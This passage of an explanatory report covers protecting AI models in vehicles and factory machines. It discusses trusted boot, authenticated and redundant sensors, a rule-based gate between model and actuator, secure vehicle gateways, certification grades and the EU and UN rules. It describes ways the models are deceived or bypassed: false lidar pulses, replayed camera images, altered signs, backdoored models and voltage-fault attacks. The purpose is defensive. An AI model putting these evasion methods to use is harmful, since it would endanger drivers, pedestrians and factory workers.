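- He can send false light pulses to a lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. The distance is *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time until the pulse returns. A false pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds after the lidar fires looks like an object 15 metres away.
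- He can replace a factory's inspection camera with a device that repeatedly sends old pictures of good parts. The model correctly reports that the pictures show good parts while scratched ones go past.

In all three cases, the startup measurements match and the proof of execution is valid. The model computes its answer from the data it receives, but those data do not accurately describe the road or the conveyor.

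### What the startup check is good for

Defenders of trusted hardware can fairly say that the startup check was never meant to secure a model's inputs. Microsoft acknowledges that signed programs and code integrity checks were not designed for hostile inputs that steer a model, but still recommends them alongside other controls.

The stronger part of the reply is that other defences depend on the check. A program that compares camera and radar data, or one that limits what the model may do, is useless if an attacker can replace the kernel and switch the program off. By blocking altered software at startup, the check prevents a large class of attacks that would defeat those defences.

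The attacks on production cars support this. Kayondo and colleagues attribute three of their five examples partly to a failure to ensure that only authenticated software could run. In the Jeep attack, for instance, the researchers installed malicious firmware on the gateway and demonstrated remote control of the brakes, engine and transmission at motorway speeds. A reliable signature check might have stopped them from installing that firmware. Kayondo and colleagues attribute the other two examples, the BMW attack and the later Tesla attack, to other weaknesses, including a lack of limits on which messages each application may send.

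This is a good argument for using trusted hardware, but it doesn't show that the fifth premise is true. The Trusted Computing Group promises more about hostile environments than a software check can establish. The premise holds only if the model is sound, its weights stay unchanged while it runs, its sensors report the real scene and its output reaches the actuator intact. Each of these conditions needs separate measures to secure it.

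### Authenticated sensors, redundancy and plausibility

An authenticated sensor shares a secret key with the AI computer. It uses the key to calculate a short code from each frame and a counter, and sends the code with the frame. The computer repeats the calculation and rejects frames with a wrong code or an old counter value. It therefore rejects old pictures sent by a replacement camera, provided the attacker does not have the key. The check does not detect stickers on a sign, because the real camera sends a genuine picture of them. An attacker may also try to extract the key from the sensor as well as from the computer.

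Redundant sensors help if they work differently. Two identical cameras will both see the altered sign, while a radar and a camera are harder to fool together. The protection also depends on how the car combines their readings. Suppose each sensor misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and their errors are independent. If either sensor can trigger braking, the car misses one pedestrian in a million. If both must detect the pedestrian before the car brakes, it misses about one in 500, about twice the rate of a single sensor.

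If either of a vehicle's two sensors can trigger emergency braking, an attacker has to deceive only one to cause a false stop, but both to prevent braking. The manufacturer therefore has to decide which outcome is more dangerous at a given speed. This reasoning fails if the attacker can disrupt both sensors at once, for example through a shared power supply.

A plausibility check compares new data with what is physically possible. At 100 kilometres an hour and 30 frames a second, a car gets about 93 centimetres closer to a stationary object with each frame. If an object appears 15 metres ahead on an open road, and the previous frame showed nothing near 16 metres, the reading is suspicious. But a child who steps out from behind a parked van also appears suddenly, so ignoring every implausible object would be reckless. The car should slow down while other sensors confirm or reject the object.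 A patient attacker can also evade the check by making a false object approach at a believable speed.

### A gate between the model and the machine

None of these measures guarantees that the model will be right, so designers can also limit what happens when it is wrong. Microsoft recommends a rule-based program, called the mediator, that treats the model's output as only a suggestion. The mediator allows only listed actions, restricts their settings and limits how often they can occur. It must not be another AI model, and it needs its own protection and attestation.

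For a robot arm, the rules might allow movement only inside a marked area, and at no more than 0.25 metres per second while the safety fence is open. Even an attacker with a perfect backdoor could not make the arm swing at full speed towards a worker. An interlock could prevent a press from closing while a hand interrupts a light beam, regardless of the camera model's output. Microsoft acknowledges that an action can satisfy every rule and still be unsafe.

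A gate that only refuses actions gives little protection when the danger is that the model does nothing. If a deceived model reports an empty road, it sends no braking request for the gate to examine. The car needs a second route to the brakes. A simple controller could use radar to calculate the deceleration needed to stop before an obstacle:

*a* = *v*²/(2*d*)

Here *v* is the car's speed relative to the obstacle and *d* is the distance to it. At 100 kilometres an hour and 60 metres, *a* is about 6.4 metres per second squared, which is hard braking. A rule that applies the brakes when *a* exceeds 6 would stop the car even if the AI model failed to detect the obstacle. But the rule may also brake for a false radar echo, so the manufacturer has to test it as carefully as the model.

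Commands also need protection on their way through the car. Kayondo and colleagues designed SECV for the connection between a car's internet-connected computer and its internal network. The gateway there normally judges a message by its type and cannot tell which application sent it. SECV adds this information in five steps:

1. At startup, a bootloader measures the software in the connected computer's TEE and sends signed evidence to a hardware security module in the gateway.
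2. The TEE and the security module set up a shared key.
3. When an application wants to send a command, a small protected part of the kernel tells the TEE which application it is.
4. The TEE checks whether that application may send that command. If so, it adds a cryptographic proof.
5. The gateway forwards the command only if the proof is valid.

A compromised operating system cannot produce the proof because the key stays in the TEE. The researchers built the system on automotive chips with Arm's TrustZone. Sending messages took 6.5 per cent longer on average, and the system lost an extra 1.5 per cent of messages during extreme bursts of traffic. That loss would be serious for a braking command sent only once. If the car sent three copies and the losses were independent, it would lose all three about three times in a million, but losses during a burst probably occur together.

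SECV verifies the sender of a command, but not whether the command makes sense. The gateway will forward a braking request from any approved driver-assistance program with permission to make one, even if a backdoor caused the request. Kayondo and colleagues focus on remote attackers, malicious applications and compromised operating systems. Someone with physical access to the car's computer might use a voltage fault to attack the TEE or the bootloader that measures it. A module plugged directly into the internal network, like those of the Korean Tesla owners, might bypass the gateway.

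## What certification, standards and law require

Few buyers or regulators can test all of these protections themselves, so they rely on written statements from others. A brochure may use the word "guarantee" for a vendor's own claim, a laboratory's certificate or a declaration that the product complies with the law, although these provide very different levels of assurance.

The chip maker NXP advertises SecEdge's firmware TPM with AI model protection and "CRA compliance, all in a software package". The CRA is the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which sets security rules for connected products. The advertisement lists no attacks that anyone has tested the product against. Software alone cannot provide compliance, because the Act also requires manufacturers to report exploited vulnerabilities, supply security updates and check the components they buy from others.

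A certificate is evidence of a product's security because a laboratory has examined the product, but it covers only a particular version and particular criteria. Manufacturers can be penalized for breaking the law, but the law often requires only "appropriate" protection. Even if a thief extracts the model, the certificate may be accurate and the manufacturer may have complied with the law.

### How laboratories grade physical protection

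ISO/IEC 19790, the international standard for cryptographic modules such as TPMs, has four levels. In simplified form, they require the following physical protection:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components |
| 2 | Tamper evidence, such as a coating or seal that shows damage |
| 3 | A hard coating or strong enclosure; opening a cover erases unprotected secrets; abnormal voltage or temperature must not compromise security |
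| 4 | Detection of intrusion from any direction, with erasure of secrets; protection against deliberately induced faults |

Most commercial TPMs reach only Level 1 or 2, according to sigma star, and manufacturers usually reserve the higher levels for dedicated hardware security modules. A TPM is a small, cheap chip without a battery, so it cannot easily have the alarmed enclosure of a bank module. The grading method also lowers the result, because a module's overall level is the lowest of its grades in several areas, including user authentication. A chip with good physical protection can therefore have a Level 2 certificate. Buyers need to see the separate physical grade, because Level 2 is not evidence that the chip withstands voltage faults.

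Common Criteria, another international certification scheme, grades resistance by the effort an attack takes. Evaluators try to break the product and score the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment they need. The total is the "attack potential", which ranges from basic to high. The widely advertised "EAL" number mainly describes how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. Resistance is graded separately, from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, where 4 means the product resists attacks of moderate potential and 5 means it resists those of high potential. The Trusted Computing Group's certification profile for PC TPMs requires AVA_VAN.4, so a TPM with a modest ISO level may still have withstood demanding attacks.

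Certified products can also contain serious flaws. The Infineon chips that generated weak RSA keys had certificates under both Common Criteria and the US equivalent of ISO/IEC 19790. A chip's certificate does not cover the rest of the computer. Even a TPM with the highest grade would not have protected Moxa's gateway, because the gateway's software let the disk key cross the circuit board unencrypted.

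### A claim that somebody can check

Oesch and colleagues want vendors to state the attacker's resources and the physical attacks they tested, mitigated or excluded. For an inspection camera, an invented example might read:

> This claim covers processor revision 2 with boot firmware 4.1. Two experienced engineers spent six weeks attacking the startup check on five devices, with voltage and electromagnetic equipment worth 50,000 euros. None of their two million recorded attempts started unsigned software. They also failed to capture the disk key on its way from the TPM. Nobody tested whether power use reveals the model's weights. Attacks that open the chip are out of scope.

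A buyer can use the claim to see which attacks it leaves out. It does not cover theft through power measurements, for instance, so a company worried about that has to ask for another test.

Failed attacks also provide only limited evidence that a device is secure. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence, so two million failures put it below 1.5 in a million. An attacker could still need only about five and a half hours on average at 33.38 attempts a second, the rate researchers achieved on Tesla's Hardware 4. More generally, a test that runs for *T* hours without success rules out average waits shorter than about *T*/3. To claim that a break-in takes at least a month on average, a laboratory would need three months of failed attempts, which it could divide among several devices. The result holds only if the attacker has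 no better method than the testers.

### What the rules for cars cover

*UN Regulation No. 155* (United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, 2025) makes cybersecurity a condition of type approval, the official approval of a vehicle model before sale. According to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since 7 July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026.

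The manufacturer needs a security management certificate, valid for at most three years, and a separate approval for each vehicle type. It must make an "exhaustive" risk assessment, take "proportionate" measures against the risks it finds, and test those measures. The authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle. The manufacturer's security management must also cover each vehicle type until no vehicles of that type are left in operation. This rule is useful for computers that stay in use for 10 or 20 years.

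The risk assessment has to consider a list of threats, several of which match attacks in the earlier sections:

| Threat in the regulation | Example | Protection it lists |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised hardware, or replaced sensors | A device between the camera and the computer | Measures to prevent and detect unauthorised access |
| Debug ports or developer certificates left in the product | Android test keys in a Honda | Good development practice and security testing |
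| Extraction of cryptographic keys | The model key in Tesla's Hardware 4 | Secure key storage, for example in a security module |
| Extraction of proprietary software | Copying a driving model | Access control |
| Falsified settings for brakes or other key functions | A braking threshold that no pedestrian can reach | Access control |
| Forged software updates | A malicious kernel in an update | Secure update procedures |

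The regulation does not mention secure boot, measured boot or AI models, and it lists security modules only as an example. A manufacturer may use another suitable measure if a listed one is irrelevant or insufficient. This freedom is deliberate, and a 2022 workshop of national authorities concluded that the list should not become a checklist, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022). A buyer therefore cannot infer from type approval that a car has a hardware root of trust.

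UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to protect the authenticity and integrity of software updates. After a failed update, the vehicle must either return to the previous version or enter a safe state. If rollback protection already blocks the previous version, the vehicle must enter a safe state.

ISO/SAE 21434, which many manufacturers use to meet Regulation 155, describes how to find, assess and treat risks throughout a vehicle's life. The 2021 edition does not prescribe particular technologies, so a company can follow it without using secure boot. Regulation 155 mentions the standard only as an example of the knowledge approval staff should have.

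China's GB 44495-2024 requires a car's software update system to protect its root of trust, bootloader and firmware from tampering, or to prevent them from starting normally if they have been tampered with. The car must also check the authenticity and integrity of update packages and protect its stored keys from unauthorised access. The standard does not require a TPM. It has applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026 and will apply to already approved types from 1 January 2028.

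### Rating attacks that need physical access

The manufacturer's risk assessment largely determines how well a car must withstand physical attacks. Regulation 155 requires protection proportionate to the risk, and the authority's tests focus on risks the manufacturer has rated high. A low rating can therefore mean both weaker protection and less testing.

ISO/SAE 21434 suggests several ways to rate how feasible an attack is. The simplest is based only on how the attacker reaches the target, so an attack over a network is rated "high" and one that needs physical access is rated "very low". Another method adds up points for the effort an attack takes, much as Common Criteria does. A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, and 25 or more means very low.

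The two methods can give opposite results. Suppose a research team needs six months to develop a voltage attack on the driving computer of a car it owns, and then publishes the attack. A skilled technician follows the instructions and repeats it on their own car in a day.

| Factor | Research team | Technician |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 17 (up to six months) | 0 (up to one day) |
| Expertise | 6 (expert) | 3 (proficient) |
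| Knowledge of the design | 0 (public) | 0 (public) |
| Opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) | 0 (unlimited access) |
| Equipment | 4 (specialised) | 4 (specialised) |
| Total | 27 | 7 |
| Feasibility by effort | Very low | High |
| Feasibility by access | Very low | Very low |

The access method does not reflect the change at all. A manufacturer using it could give the attack the same rating the day before publication and ten years later.

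Manufacturers still have good reasons to give physical attacks a low rating. Most of these attacks scale poorly, so fixing network flaws first may save more people. If manufacturers rated every attack that works in a laboratory as high, the authority could no longer tell where to concentrate its tests.

But this reasoning fails if opening one car yields a model, key or firmware flaw that the whole fleet shares. If attackers can exploit the flaw over the internet, the manufacturer should rate the whole attack by what it takes to open one car and then reach the others through the network. Rating it very unlikely because it starts with physical access ignores the remote attacks that follow. The access method is reasonable for a stranger who attacks one parked car at a time, but not for the theft of a shared key or model.

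### What the industrial standard asks at each level

IEC 62443-4-2 sets security requirements for the components of industrial control systems. It is voluntary unless a contract or law makes it binding. Its four security levels assume increasingly capable attackers. For embedded devices such as controllers, the 2019 edition asks for the following:

| Level | Assumed attacker | Startup software | Physical tampering |
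|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who causes harm by accident or casually | Check its integrity | No requirement |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple means and few resources | Also check its authenticity with the supplier's root of trust | Resist and detect unauthorised physical access |
| 3 | An attacker with sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems | As at level 2 | Also send an automatic notification of an attempt |
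| 4 | As at level 3, but with extensive resources | As at level 2 | As at level 3 |

The device must also be able to receive updates, and from level 2 it must check that they are authentic and intact.

This is much more concrete than the UN regulation. But the requirements for startup and physical tampering barely increase at the higher levels, although the assumed attacker becomes far more capable. From level 3 upward, the standard requires hardware protection for certain authentication keys, which need not include the key that decrypts an AI model. It also does not specify how many attempts to induce a fault a startup check must withstand. A factory that buys a level 4 gateway should still ask for the test results.

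### The Cyber Resilience Act and its exemption for vehicles

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most connected hardware and software sold in the EU, including factory gateways. The Act is technology-neutral, so it does not require a TPM. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, but most other duties start on 11 December 2027. Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach 15 million euros or 2.5 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

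Products already on the market before December 2027 have to meet the main requirements only if somebody substantially modifies them later, so a gateway sold in 2026 could run until 2036 without having to meet the new design rules. The reporting duty covers these older products too.

The Act excludes type-approved vehicles because the UN regulations already cover their security. Automotive IQ's *Article 2(2)(c) Exempts Your Vehicle From the EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the exemption does not extend to everything inside the vehicle. If a haulage company buys an AI driver-monitoring camera and fits it to its lorries, the camera's manufacturer has to comply with the Act, but the same camera is exempt if the lorry's manufacturer included it in the type approval. The manufacturer of a non-exempt product must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about an exploited vulnerability,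 a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a remedy becoming available.

The Act requires products to protect programs and settings against changes that the user has not authorised. This helps a factory owner if a technician installs a modified kernel without permission. It does little to help a manufacturer protect its model from the factory owner, because the owner is the user.

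### Protection against corruption in machinery

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, applies to industrial robots and presses but not to type-approved vehicles. Section 1.1.9 of its third annex, "Protection against corruption", comes closer to tamper detection than the other EU rules do. In a press that uses a camera model to watch for hands, for example:

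- The manufacturer must identify the software and data that are critical for safety, and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption.
- Hardware that gives access to the critical software needs similar protection, and the press must collect evidence of interventions in it.
- The press must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely.
- It must also collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration, whether legitimate or not.

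Measured boot could supply some of this evidence, but the regulation does not prescribe a method. A separate rule requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", where appropriate to the risk. These duties concern safety, so they do not address copying the model without changing the press.

The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. In January 2026, industry associations asked the Commission to postpone section 1.1.9 until the Cyber Resilience Act applies in December 2027. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) argues that the rule is unclear, that the technical standards would not arrive until late 2026, and that manufacturers might have to prove compliance twice. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the delay. The EU amended the regulation in July 2026 but kept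 the January 2027 date.

Manufacturers can sometimes assess their own machines. According to draft minutes of the Commission's Machinery Expert Group (2026), an independent body must always examine products in the stricter category, which includes certain AI safety systems. In the other category, the manufacturer can declare conformity itself if it fully applies official standards that cover all the relevant requirements, so the delay to those standards could lead to more outside examinations.

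### Why Article 15 rarely applies directly

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act addresses attacks on AI most directly. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, these systems must include measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained models, inputs designed to mislead the model, and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not require trusted hardware.

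However, Article 15 does not directly apply to the driving model in a type-approved car, because the AI Act leaves such products to vehicle law. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, did the same for machinery. According to EUROGIP, a French workplace safety organisation, the change exempts these machines from the AI Act's technical obligations. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, a press must meet the general rules on corruption and control systems. These include limits on machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, which must not, for example, act outside their defined task and movement space.

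The Omnibus also clarifies that quality control unrelated to safety is not a safety function, so a camera that only rejects scratched parts would not become high-risk on that ground. An AI safety component in a public water supply could be high-risk under a separate part of the AI Act, and Article 15 would then apply to it from 2 December 2027.

| Rule | Does it demand a hardware root of trust? | What it demands | Does it mention AI? |
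|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | No; security modules are an example | Proportionate protection against assessed risks | No |
| UN Regulation 156 | No | Authentic, intact updates and a safe outcome if one fails | No |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | No | A process for managing risk | No |
| GB 44495 | It requires a protected root of trust but no particular chip | An update system that resists tampering or does not start normally | No |
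| IEC 62443-4-2 | A root of trust from level 2; hardware protection for some keys from level 3 | Startup checks and tamper detection, depending on the level | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No | Security appropriate to the risk | High-risk AI systems, through a link to Article 15 |
| Machinery Regulation | No | Protection against corruption and evidence of interventions | "Self-evolving" systems; more rules by August 2028 |
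| AI Act, Article 15 | No | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Yes, including attacks on models and training data |

None of these rules requires a car or factory computer to withhold its AI model until the operating system has passed a check. A buyer who wants that has to put it in the contract. The Cyber Resilience Act expressly allows companies and public bodies to set stricter requirements for the products they buy, so a factory could demand a fault-injection report for its gateways even though the law does not require one.
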